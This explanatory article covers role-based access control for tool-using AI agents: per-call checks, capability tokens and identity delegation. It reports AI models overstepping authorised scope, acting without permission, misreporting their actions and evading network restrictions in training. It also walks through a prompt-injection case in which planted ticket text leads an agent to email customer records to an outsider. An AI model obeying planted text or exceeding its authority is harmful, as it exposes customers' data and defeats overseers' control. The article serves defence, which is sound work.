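# Role-Based Access Control for AI Agents: Scoped Capability Tokens, Action Classes and Recipient Checks

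## Classical role-based access control and what it assumes about the requester

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines who may do what in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as bank teller or pharmacist, and assigns people to the roles that match their jobs. People get permissions only through their roles, so when a teller moves to the loans department, the administrator replaces the teller's role instead of updating permissions on each file and program.

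Here, an AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that makes a system outside the model do something, such as look up a record, pay out money or send a message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

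When an agent works for an employee, the obvious choice is to let it use the employee's role. The access check still returns a decision, but the agent composes its own requests, and text it reads can influence them. To fill gaps in the classical model, organisations therefore supplement roles with an access decision on every tool call, short-lived tokens limited to one operation, stricter handling of irreversible actions, and checks on who receives what the agent sends.

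### From a 1992 paper to a standard

Multi-user computer systems had some form of roles in the 1970s, but there was no agreed definition. Official security thinking in the United States came from the Department of Defense, whose 1983 criteria recognised two types of access control. Under discretionary access control, users who have access to an object may pass that access on to others. Under mandatory access control, document labels and people's clearances determine who can read what.

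Ferraiolo and Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) that discretionary control, the usual choice outside the military, suited many companies and civilian agencies badly. They reasoned that the hospital or bank owns the records a nurse or teller works with, so the employee should not be free to give others access to them. A doctor may prescribe medicine but has no authority to pass that right to a nurse.

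Ferraiolo and Kuhn reduced the scheme to three rules about a subject, meaning a person or a program running on that person's behalf. A subject can execute a transaction only if it has an active role, the organisation has authorised the subject for that role, and the transaction is authorised for that role. They point out that meeting these conditions does not guarantee that the transaction will be allowed. A trainee supervisor, for example, might hold the supervisor role with extra restrictions. Most of the controls that designers now add for agents are likewise extra conditions that the three rules leave room for.

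"Transaction" also had a narrow meaning. It was a procedure plus the data it touches, which the designer tied together in advance. A bare "read" did not count because it was not tied to particular data. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, bank tellers execute deposits and an accounting supervisor executes corrections. Both need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they may run different programs. Much of the safety therefore depended on programs that somebody had examined and trusted before anyone used them.

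Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, complained that RBAC still meant different things to different vendors, and defined four related models: a base model, one with a hierarchy of roles, one with constraints, and one with both. NIST traces its later model to the 1992 paper and records that in 2004 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), through its information technology committee, adopted a proposal by Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn as the standard INCITS 359. The standard, ANSI's *Information technology* (2004), has two parts: a reference model that defines users, roles, permissions, operations and objects, and a specification of the features an RBAC system must have. ANSI now marks that edition as historical.

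### The model and its access check

The base model of Sandhu and colleagues starts from four sets: users *U*, roles *R*, permissions *P* and sessions *S*. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one object or class of objects. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet* (Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn, NIST, 1999) builds permissions from pairs of an operation and an object. The simplest permission is a single pair (*op*, *ob*), such as (append, treatment record).

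Two relations connect the sets. User assignment, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, lists which users belong to which roles. Permission assignment, *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, lists which permissions belong to which roles. Both are many-to-many, so a user can have several roles, and several roles can share a permission.

A session is a period of work by one user. It belongs to that user from beginning to end, and the user activates some or all of his or her roles in it. Write *roles*(*s*) for the roles active in session *s*. The session then has every permission that any of its active roles has, so the access check comes down to one line:

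allow(*s*, *op*, *ob*) ⇔ there is a role *r* ∈ *roles*(*s*) with ((*op*, *ob*), *r*) ∈ *PA*

A request passes if some role active in the session holds the permission for that operation on that object. With a role hierarchy, the check also accepts permissions held by any role junior to an active one. For example, if physician is senior to health-care provider, physicians inherit the provider's permissions. Models with constraints can also rule out certain combinations of roles, for instance so that one person cannot both initiate and authorise a payment.

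Roles reduce administrative work. If 20 support workers each need the same 15 permissions, an administrator who grants them directly has 20 × 15 = 300 assignments to keep correct. Assigning the workers and permissions to a role reduces this to 20 + 15 = 35. Ferraiolo and colleagues show that a role always requires fewer assignments when a job has more than two holders and more than two permissions. Sandhu and colleagues report, from a NIST study of 28 organisations, that a role's permissions tend to change slowly compared with its membership, so the saving lasts.

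### One request, two emails

Dana works in customer support at an online shop. Her role, *support*, gives her permission to use five tools: search_tickets, read_customer, issue_refund, delete_customer and send_email. The role includes delete_customer because customers sometimes ask the shop to erase their accounts. Dana's agent runs in her session, so it can call all five tools. She tells it to refund 30 euros on ticket 418 and email the customer about it.

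To do that, the agent has to read the ticket. An outsider has got there first. By replying to the ticket's email thread, this person has planted a paragraph, worded like an internal notice, that asks whoever handles the ticket to send the shop's customer records to an outside address for verification. Suppose the agent complies. The role check then sees these calls:

| Tool call | Whose wish | Role check |
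|---|---|---|
| search_tickets: ticket 418 | Dana's | passes |
| read_customer: the customer on ticket 418 | Dana's | passes |
| issue_refund: ticket 418, 30 euros | Dana's | passes |
| send_email: to the customer, about the refund | Dana's | passes |
| read_customer: all other customers | the outsider's | passes |
| send_email: to the outsider, with the records | the outsider's | passes |

The formula allows both emails. In each, *op* is send_email, *ob* is the shop's outgoing mail account, and *support* holds that permission. The emails differ only in their recipient and contents, which are arguments of the call, and the formula does not include those arguments.

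RBAC does not dictate how coarse an object must be. Sandhu and colleagues expressly allow permissions as fine as one field of one record, so the shop could define "the customer on ticket 418" as an object and grant permission to email that person alone. This would stop the second email, but the permission would be useful for only a morning. An administrator would have to create and retire such permissions all day, which is the kind of work roles were meant to reduce. A coarser rule that permits email to any registered customer is easy to maintain and would block this particular outsider, but the outsider could get around it by opening an account with the shop.

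The 1992 paper points to a better reply. A tool called "send refund notice", which looks up the customer's address and fills in a fixed text, would be a transaction in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's sense, and a planted paragraph could not make it leak customer records. The trouble therefore comes partly from the tools. Like the bare "read" that Ferraiolo and Kuhn refused to count as a transaction, send_email leaves the important part open until run time. Narrow tools help with routine work, but somebody has to write each one beforehand, so they cannot cover the unforeseen requests that are largely why people want agents.

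The role still limits what the agent can do. If the planted text had been an instruction to fetch the payroll, the call would have failed because *support* has no payroll permissions. The agent also cannot widen the role. Sandhu and colleagues separate the permissions that change roles and assignments from ordinary permissions, and Dana has only ordinary ones.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

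The planted paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives Dana's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket's contents as one run of text, with no separate channel for Dana's authority, and has to infer which parts to act on. The outsider only has to write a persuasive paragraph, and doesn't need a password or a bug in the ticket system.

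Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way round authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in an access decision. They rank the principals in an agent system from the human user at the top, through the company that runs the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents, down to the tools. A ticket system or an inbox is hard to place in this order because the agent needs permission to read it, but anyone may have written the text it contains. In an injection, the agent acts on content from the bottom of the order with the authority of the person at the top. If that description is right, training a model to be more sceptical addresses only part of the problem, because the model's susceptibility matters less when the agent has less authority to misuse.

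Norm Hardy described this pattern in 1988 as the confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. His example was a compiler on a shared computer. It had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. He had no right to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead of his and let it overwrite the billing records.

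Dana's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has her authority, the outsider has none, and the access check covers only the agent's session. The risk is greater with the agent, because the compiler ran a fixed program and the user could choose only a single file name. Text that an agent takes for an instruction can determine which tools it calls, in what order and with which arguments.

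### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy's story is also the classic argument for recording rights as capabilities instead of access control lists. Both can be understood through a table with a row for every user or program, a column for every object, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list stores the table by column, so each object has a list of the people or groups who may use it, and how. A capability system stores it by row. *Relational Access Control with Bivalent Permissions in a Social Web/Collaboration Architecture* (2013) defines capability-based security as a model in which a subject gains access to an object by receiving a key or reference to it.

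The two halves of the table hold the same facts, but the checks differ. With a list, the system looks up the caller's name, whereas with capabilities the caller has to present a key and its name doesn't matter. If the compiler in Hardy's story had required users to hand over a key to the debugging file with their request, the user who named the billing file would have had no key to give. The authority to write to the file would have had to come from the user along with the file name, whereas under the list it came from the compiler.

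RBAC resembles access control lists in this respect. It adds roles between users and rights, which makes administration far easier, but a session's authority still follows from whose session it is, and every request can use all of that authority. Security engineers call this ambient authority. Dana's agent can call send_email without selecting a permission or showing where it got one, because its session already has the right.

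If the agent instead holds a key that only allows it to send one message to the customer on ticket 418, planted text that names another address has no effect. An agent with a general key to the mail account would still email the outsider, as it did with the role. Switching from access lists to capabilities therefore helps little unless someone also decides which keys to grant for each task. The format and cryptography of capability tokens, which implement these keys in practice, are covered later.

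### What the model takes for granted

Sandhu and colleagues write that a "user in this model is a human being", and the NIST paper of 1999 repeats the sentence word for word. They saw that the notion could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but set the matter aside for simplicity. This caused no problems in 1996, but the model relies on several facts about people that do not appear in its formulas and that the papers do not list as assumptions. These facts become apparent when something other than a person is using the session.

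The most basic assumption is that whoever makes a request has chosen it. In classical RBAC, the system establishes the user's identity at login and then treats each request in the session as that user's wish. This is nearly always correct for a person at a keyboard. Surapani and colleagues observe that with an agent, the user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may be four separate parties, with planning steps and retrieved documents in between. Dana did log in and the session is hers, but that doesn't establish whether she wanted the second email.

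RBAC also assumes that a person's job determines the access they need. Ferraiolo and Kuhn define least privilege as identifying the user's job, determining the minimum set of privileges it requires, and granting nothing more. Dana needs all five tools over a year, so *support* satisfies the principle. For the refund on ticket 418, the agent needs only one ticket, one customer record, one payment and one email, and it doesn't need delete_customer. A person mostly leaves permissions unused when the day's work doesn't require them, but an injected instruction can make the agent use any permission it holds.

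The model's sessions partly address this problem. A user can keep a powerful role switched off until it is needed, so Dana could work under a weaker role that doesn't permit deletion. But the base model leaves the choice of active roles entirely to the user. If the agent makes that choice, the planted text can influence it too. If Dana makes it, she can switch off only permissions that the administrator has put in separate roles, and no administrator will have made a role for ticket 418 alone.

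Classical role-based access control also assumes that the requester has judgement. Organisations assign people to roles based on their responsibilities and qualifications, as Sandhu and colleagues put it, and these bring with them much that permissions don't express. A support worker who found a note in a ticket asking for the whole customer file would probably think it odd and ask a colleague. She would also know that she could lose her job for sending it. This kind of restraint makes it tolerable for people to hold permissions they don't need, and organisations may be tempted to expect the same restraint from a well-trained model.

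Recent experience at OpenAI is a reason not to rely on it. In September 2026 the company dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when that could be unsafe. At times it also failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure that it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. Customers want persistent agents, so the pressure to build them is unlikely to go away.

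These are press accounts of a company's own tests. They give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell from them how often such a model would overstep. OpenAI caught the problem before release and brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the slides, documents and spreadsheets Astra generates follow the user's directions more closely, but that is different from staying within its authority. For a shop like Dana's, the most important detail may be that GPT-6.1, by Reuters' account, showed more deception than its predecessor, which means restraint can get worse from one version to the next. The shop will change models several times while the *support* role stays the same, so it should protect customer records by denying the agent permission to send them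 out, whichever version is running.

The last assumption is that the requester works at human speed. The formula doesn't account for the number or timing of requests, so the ten-thousandth read_customer call in an hour passes just as the first did. This hardly matters with people. If the shop has 40,000 customers, an employee who opened one record every 30 seconds would need about 333 hours, or 42 working days, to see them all, and someone would surely notice. An agent making ten calls a second would finish in 67 minutes.

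Human supervision may not close that gap, even when supervisors expect trouble. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

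## Deciding each tool call: whose permissions count and where they are checked

Classical RBAC already checks every request, but the result for a given operation and object is always the same while the same roles are active. That is why both emails in Dana's session passed. A per-call decision for an agent uses more facts, so of two calls to the same tool in the same session, one can be allowed and the other denied.

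Surapani and colleagues list seven inputs to the decision on a tool call: the chain of principals behind the call, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the task, the time and state of the session, and the call's provenance, meaning the record of where a value in the call came from. Such checks follow the principle of complete mediation, which is older than RBAC. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term in 1975 for the rule that a system should check every access when it happens instead of relying on an earlier approval.

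Surapani and colleagues see the common shortcut of approving a whole tool or account before an agent starts work as weak, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. Reviewing a log afterwards can't undo a payment, though it helps investigators.

### Five layers of principals

The ranking of principals by Surapani and colleagues has five layers, and each plays a different part in the decision. In Dana's shop they would look like this:

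| Layer | In the shop | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0. User | Dana | Her request is the source of authority for everything below |
| 1. Operator | The shop | Chooses the model and tools, sets policy and issues credentials |
| 2. Main agent | The support agent | Plans the work and proposes calls |
| 3. Sub-agent | An agent that drafts emails | Does part of the work and should have less authority than the main agent |
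| 4. Tool endpoint | Ticket system, payment service, mail server | Carries out calls, and returns text that anyone may have written |

The user's and the operator's permissions limit each other. Dana may ask for something that shop policy forbids, and the shop may connect the agent to tools that Dana has no right to use. The two agent layers add no authority of their own. Surapani and colleagues regard models as unreliable judges of their own permissions, though they don't assume malice. A model's proposed call is therefore only a request until another component approves it.

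Authority easily grows when an agent hands a task to a sub-agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task is read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call.

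Catching this payment requires two separate records. A delegation record, which tracks who passed authority to whom, would show that the user granted only read access. A provenance record would show that the request came from the inbox. Surapani and colleagues want each call checked against both, because a valid chain of credentials doesn't show where the idea for the call came from.

### The intersection rule

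A simple rule combines the permissions of the different parties. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe an access control system for agents that work on cloud network equipment. Under their rule, an agent may do only what the user's permissions, the agent's own role and the circumstances of the task all allow. Write *User*, *Agent* and *Task* for the sets of calls that each allows. A call *c* then has to belong to all of them:

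allow(*c*) ⇔ *c* ∈ *User* ∩ *Agent* ∩ *Task*

With a numerical limit, the intersection comes down to the smallest number. Suppose that Dana's role permits refunds of up to 200 euros, the shop has registered the agent for refunds of up to 50, and the task on ticket 418 allows 30. The agent can refund at most min(200, 50, 30) = 30 euros. Suppose also that the registration leaves out delete_customer but permits email to any address, and that the task covers only ticket 418 and its customer. The checks then give these results:

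| Tool call | Dana's role | Agent's registration | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 30 euros on ticket 418 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Refund 45 euros on ticket 418 | yes | yes | no | blocked |
| Refund 120 euros on ticket 418 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| Delete the customer on ticket 418 | yes | no | no | blocked |
| Email customer records to the outsider | yes | yes | no | blocked |

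The registration is needed for tasks that give no figure, even though the task limit blocks everything the registration blocks here. If Dana had written "refund whatever the customer is owed", the registration would cap the refund at 50 euros. If the shop moved her to a job without refund rights, the limit would fall to zero, whatever the task and the registration allowed. Repeated calls need a further limit, because ten refunds of 30 euros would each pass these checks unless the task permits only one.

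The difficult part is getting the task limit, because Dana types a sentence and the access check needs a ticket number, an amount and a list of recipients. Surapani and colleagues note that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the software to infer the permissions. If a model infers them, planted text may influence the result. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls it circular to let a model write or widen its own scope, because an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the scope too. Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy come from any model's output at any stage, including when an administrator prepares the policy in advance.

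That condition would stop the shop from using a model to translate Dana's sentence into limits. A looser design could let a model propose the limits before the agent reads the outsider's paragraph in the ticket, and ask Dana to confirm them. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a research system that derives precise limits from natural-language instructions. They warn that the division into tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user intended. For routine refunds, the shop can avoid the problem with a form in which Dana enters the ticket number and the amount herself. For open-ended requests, it has to choose between Mellafe Zuvic's strict condition and an agent that can handle unforeseen work.

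### The role as a ceiling

Under the intersection rule, a role is still necessary for a call to be approved, but no longer sufficient. Surapani and colleagues treat roles similarly. They find a role such as "support assistant" too coarse for deciding single calls, since each decision depends on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. They therefore keep roles for broad entitlements and add other mechanisms for the details.

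The best-known alternative to roles is attribute-based access control, which evaluates facts about the requester, the object and the situation. It can express far more than roles can, but it needs a source for those facts, and an agent's software may have no source for the purpose of a call other than the model itself. In that case, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the model supplies the evidence used to approve its own call.

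Roles can also be more precise. Malik and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, set permissions at five levels: platform membership, the tool, the function within the tool, the function's parameter values, and run-time conditions, such as whether there is an open incident. The software checks these in order for every call, and a failure at any level blocks the call. A single role can span several tools. Their example role for network operations staff lets the holder read network layout data, view devices through a proxy and read workflows. It also requires the data centre's name to begin with dc1-, dc2- or dc3-, so the same read function works for three sites and fails for all others.

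Another of Malik and colleagues' example roles can change configurations, except in environments whose names contain "prod-". An environment named "production-eu" would not match that pattern, so the change would go through. A pattern that lists allowed names is safer because names nobody thought of stay blocked. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that patterns compare text and can't capture every restriction that depends on meaning. For example, a pattern can check that a refund includes a well-formed ticket number, but not that Dana meant that ticket.

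Precise roles mean more rules to maintain. Malik and colleagues dealt with this by having the team that runs each tool maintain its policy file, with a colleague reviewing each change before it takes effect. After the switch from central administration, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. These figures compare one organisation before and after the switch, so other improvements over the same months may have contributed. Malik and colleagues also list as a limitation that tool teams must know enough about security to write sound rules.

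The company's own figures, covering eight months and more than 20 agents, show no unauthorised writes, 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions, all blocked, and a wrongful denial rate of 0.3 per cent. The check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. The figures are not entirely consistent, since the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day and the results table gives 450. "Unauthorised" presumably also means against the policy, so a harmful write that a careless rule permitted wouldn't be counted. The agents had few chances to make such a write, because the system doesn't let them write to core services or network devices. They must pass those changes to scripts that people wrote and tested beforehand.

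Perhaps the more useful finding is that even when nobody was attacking the agents, the models regularly issued calls to tools outside their permissions because they hallucinated capabilities. Most denials were based on parameter values, which classical RBAC usually has no rules for.

### When the agent picks its own role

In the classical base model, users decide which of their roles are active. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) let the agent make that choice. They describe Skilder, their company's product, which sits between an agent and its tools.

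At the start of a session, Skilder fixes the roles that the session may use. The agent receives a catalogue with the names and short descriptions of these roles, but not their tools. To get a role's tools, the agent calls a function named learn with the role's name. Skilder returns the role's instructions and unlocks its tools, then carries out calls to those tools and refuses all others. If the conversation moves to another subject, the agent can learn a second role from the catalogue. A role can also limit arguments, such as a maximum of 500 dollars per refund, and Skilder enforces these limits regardless of the model's output.

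The agent activates the role, but it can choose only from a list that someone else wrote. In one test case, a security investigator's session includes roles for fraud, support and system administration but not billing. If the agent tries to learn the billing role to export a customer's personal data, Skilder refuses before unlocking anything.

The learning step gives much weaker protection than the catalogue. Planted text that can get an agent to make a forbidden call can presumably get it to learn another role first, if the catalogue offers one. Roles also stay available once learned, so the agent's permissions only grow during a session and may end up covering the whole catalogue. For Dana's shop, the real limit is therefore the set of roles fixed at the start, which should be as small as her work allows. The learning step does keep tools away from an agent that never needs them, and the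 log records each added role. In the company's own tests, on a simulated version of the server, no forbidden call went through.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The intersection rule works only if the checking component can tell which user and which agent are behind a call. That depends on how the agent identifies itself. There are three usual arrangements, and each produces a different log entry for the same refund:

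| Identity | Permissions that apply | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | The account's, for every user | "support-bot refunded 30 euros on ticket 418" |
| Dana's own credentials | All of Dana's | "Dana refunded 30 euros on ticket 418" |
| The agent's identity, acting for Dana | Those that Dana and the agent both have | "support-agent, for Dana, refunded 30 euros on ticket 418" |

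A shared service account belongs to software, and everyone who uses the agent works through it. It is quick to set up, but the payment service has no information about Dana, so it can't apply her 200-euro limit. An employee with no refund rights could get a refund issued by asking the agent. This is another confused deputy problem, but without an outsider. The log records that the bot made the payment but not who asked for it.

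If the agent uses Dana's credentials, her limits apply, but the service can't distinguish the agent from Dana and so can't enforce the agent's 50-euro limit. When the agent sends the outsider's email, the log lists Dana as the sender of the customer file to a stranger, and she may find it hard to prove otherwise.

For the third arrangement, the agent needs its own identity and a way to show that it is acting for someone. OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account with another, has an extension for this called token exchange. Dana signs in, and the agent's software obtains a token that represents her. It sends this token and proof of the agent's identity to the authorisation server, the component that issues tokens. The server checks that this agent may act for Dana, then issues a new token, identifying both of them, for the payment service. The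 payment service can then apply the limits on each and record both names. However, the extension also permits tokens that identify only the user. If an organisation uses those, its logs will again attribute the agent's actions to Dana.

In practice, tool calls often don't identify the user. Surapani and colleagues analysed two typical set-ups from their published specifications. In the one built on the Model Context Protocol and OAuth, the agent's software and the tool server identify themselves to each other, but the token does not identify the person behind the request. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, the operator can trace every call to the agent's account but not to a person. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions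 to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential and no traceable person more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

Acting on a user's behalf also has a practical drawback. Malik and colleagues report that their version works only while the user has an active session, which is awkward when an incident happens at night. If Dana's shop wants tickets answered while she is asleep, it has to keep one of her tokens valid for longer or give the agent its own permissions. In the second case, the agent is no longer limited by a user's role, so the shop should make the agent's registration tighter to compensate.

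Even the best of these entries would attribute the outsider's email to the agent acting for Dana. To find the real cause, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read before it made the call. Surapani and colleagues therefore want logs to record the names, the data that influenced a call, and the rule that allowed or blocked it.

### Why a visible tool is not a permitted call

Many organisations control an agent mainly by choosing which tools to show it. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, calls this capability gating (the term is unrelated to capability tokens) and contrasts it with authorising each call. Showing an agent the refund tool makes refunds possible without determining whether a particular refund, for a given amount and to a given account, is permitted. Software usually checks the format of the arguments too, but that doesn't help much, because a check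 that rejects the word "thirty" as an amount will still accept an attacker's correctly formatted account number.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three widely available packages for connecting models to tools: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. By default, none of the three checks the actual argument values in a model's call against a policy and blocks a failing call before it runs.

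LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these functions can't be relied on to block it. LlamaIndex works similarly, and when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it reports this to the model without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key that the merchant can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and currency the model supplies.

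Mellafe Zuvic objects to these packages' defaults, which let an application work in a demonstration without anyone having decided who may receive money, but does not present the findings as security flaws in the usual sense. The packages are designed to leave authorisation to the application's developers, who can add approval steps. The audit did not cover the server that Stripe runs remotely, which may do further checks.

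To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changes a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. No live model took part, so the demonstration is repeatable. LangChain's normal path applied the change to a mock payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, blocked the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts.

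ScopeGate uses no language model. It allows a call only if the policy covers the tool, restricted arguments are on their lists, and any amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. For actions with outside effects, it can also require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeat of the same request, so that a looping agent doesn't pay twice. ScopeGate blocks all other calls, including any on which the check itself crashes. An earlier version blocked amounts larger than the ceiling but let through "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because it is not larger than anything.

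How much this matters depends on how often models produce unauthorised calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60.3 per cent of cases on average, against 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models. These are attempts in a sandbox, not losses. The rate also depended heavily on how the planted text was worded. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, never complied with a crude instruction but attempted the action in 57 per cent of cases when the text presented it as part of the user's task. These results come from one author's single-turn test cases, but they suggest that a shop switching to a cheaper model could increase its exposure severalfold without changing any permissions.

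ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get round it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 rounds to adapt its attack to the reasons for each refusal. These results are not very surprising, because an attacker's account is by design not on the list. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful denials could still be one in four. A harder case would be planted text that moves Dana's refund from one verified customer to another. ScopeGate's lists stay fixed for the whole conversation, so it would allow this unless the shop loaded a separate policy for each task. Under the intersection rule, ScopeGate enforces the operator's limits but relies on someone else to supply the task's limits.

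### Where to put the check

An enforcement point is the component outside the model that lets a tool call through or blocks it. The facts it can use depend on where it sits:

| Place | Available information | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The user's request, earlier calls and, if the software tracks them, the sources of the text | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| Tool gateway, which all tool calls pass through | The tool, its arguments and the token | The task and the text behind the call, unless something passes them on |
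| Network exit | The destination and volume of traffic | What an encrypted connection contains, and misuse of a permitted service |
| The service itself | The affected record and the caller's permissions | Often everything except the last credential in the chain |

Surapani and colleagues trace one attack through several of these places. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the assistant tries to look up the salary and send it. Software around the agent can block both calls without recognising the instruction as an attack if it records that the user granted only calendar access and that the request came from an invitation.

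A check attached only to the email tool can reliably read the recipient's address, but it has no record of the invitation. It can block all outside addresses, but that would also stop messages the user wanted. A gateway in front of the mail service has the same limitation if the token carries nothing about the task. However, if a sub-agent calls the mail service directly, the check in the agent's software never runs, and only a check at the service can stop the message. Surapani and colleagues conclude that checks close to the model have the most context, while checks close to the resource have the most power to block.

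Checking at the network exit helps when, for example, an agent runs its own code and tries to contact an unknown server. It would do little for Dana, because both of her agent's emails go to the shop's mail service, which has to be on the list of permitted destinations. Network limits can also fail, as they did in OpenAI's training run of September 2026.

A gateway protects a service only if the agent has no other way to reach that service. ScopeGate can run inside the application, as a separate program next to it or at a central gateway, and Mellafe Zuvic maintains that it protects equally well in each place as long as every call with outside effects passes through it. The tests covered only the version inside the application, so they don't show how hard that condition is to meet elsewhere. A sensible precaution is to keep the services' credentials at the gateway and give the agent none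 that work without it, so that a service will refuse any call from the agent that bypasses the gateway.

A company with one agent and a fixed set of tools does not need every layer at once. For such a company, Surapani and colleagues prioritize a verified identity for the agent and an independent check on each call, followed by reliable logs. Formal delegation rules can wait until there are sub-agents or partner companies to delegate to. Dana's shop could start with a gateway that checks amounts and recipients, and let the payment service enforce the limits of her role.

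### The position of US standards bodies

NIST has not yet issued a standard answer for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, began work on the subject with a draft concept paper in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent when it can't fully predict what the agent will have to do. They also ask how it should handle authority that an agent exercises on behalf of a person, how it can tie the agent's identity to that person's, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer the agent has assembled from several sources, each with its own restrictions.

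Booth and colleagues are considering standards that include OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs a verifiable identity. For access control they name Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that represents users, objects and policies in one graph and can update policies when events occur. They do not list RBAC. They limit the project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

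Comments closed on 2 April 2026. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. In a post based on those comments, NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades, and advises organisations to build on existing standards. This advice suits shared accounts and missing names in logs, which are old problems with known remedies. It suits the question about unpredictable actions less well, because identity standards can establish who is calling but do not set the limits of a task.

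The NCCoE eventually plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. For now, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers the concept paper and an online hub with a summary of the comments. The centre has replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback, and the page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

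## Capability tokens limited to one tool and operation

Under the intersection rule, Dana's agent may make one refund of 30 euros on ticket 418. The payment service still needs to receive that limit, and roles are a poor way to convey it. If the shop created a role for each of five operations on each of the 2,000 customers who wrote to support last month, it would have 10,000 roles, and the agent would need most of them for only a few minutes. Each role would have one holder and one permission, so an administrator would have to assign the permission to the role and the role to its holder, instead of granting the permission directly. Classical roles also wouldn't specify the refund amount.

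A capability token is an unforgeable credential, usually short-lived, that carries the right to perform a stated operation within stated limits. The service checks the credential, so nobody has to create a role for every case. Roles still matter earlier, when the issuer decides which tokens a session may have.

In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) prefer tokens to access lists because agents may exist only briefly and pass work to one another. With lists, someone would have to add each new agent at every service it uses. In *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, Coetzee (2026) objects to roles because an agent hijacked by planted text keeps every permission its role grants. Coetzee's document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force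 (IETF), which sets internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is a proposal without official standing.

### One token from request to expiry

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a research system that issues a token for each tool call. A wrapper receives every call the agent proposes, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

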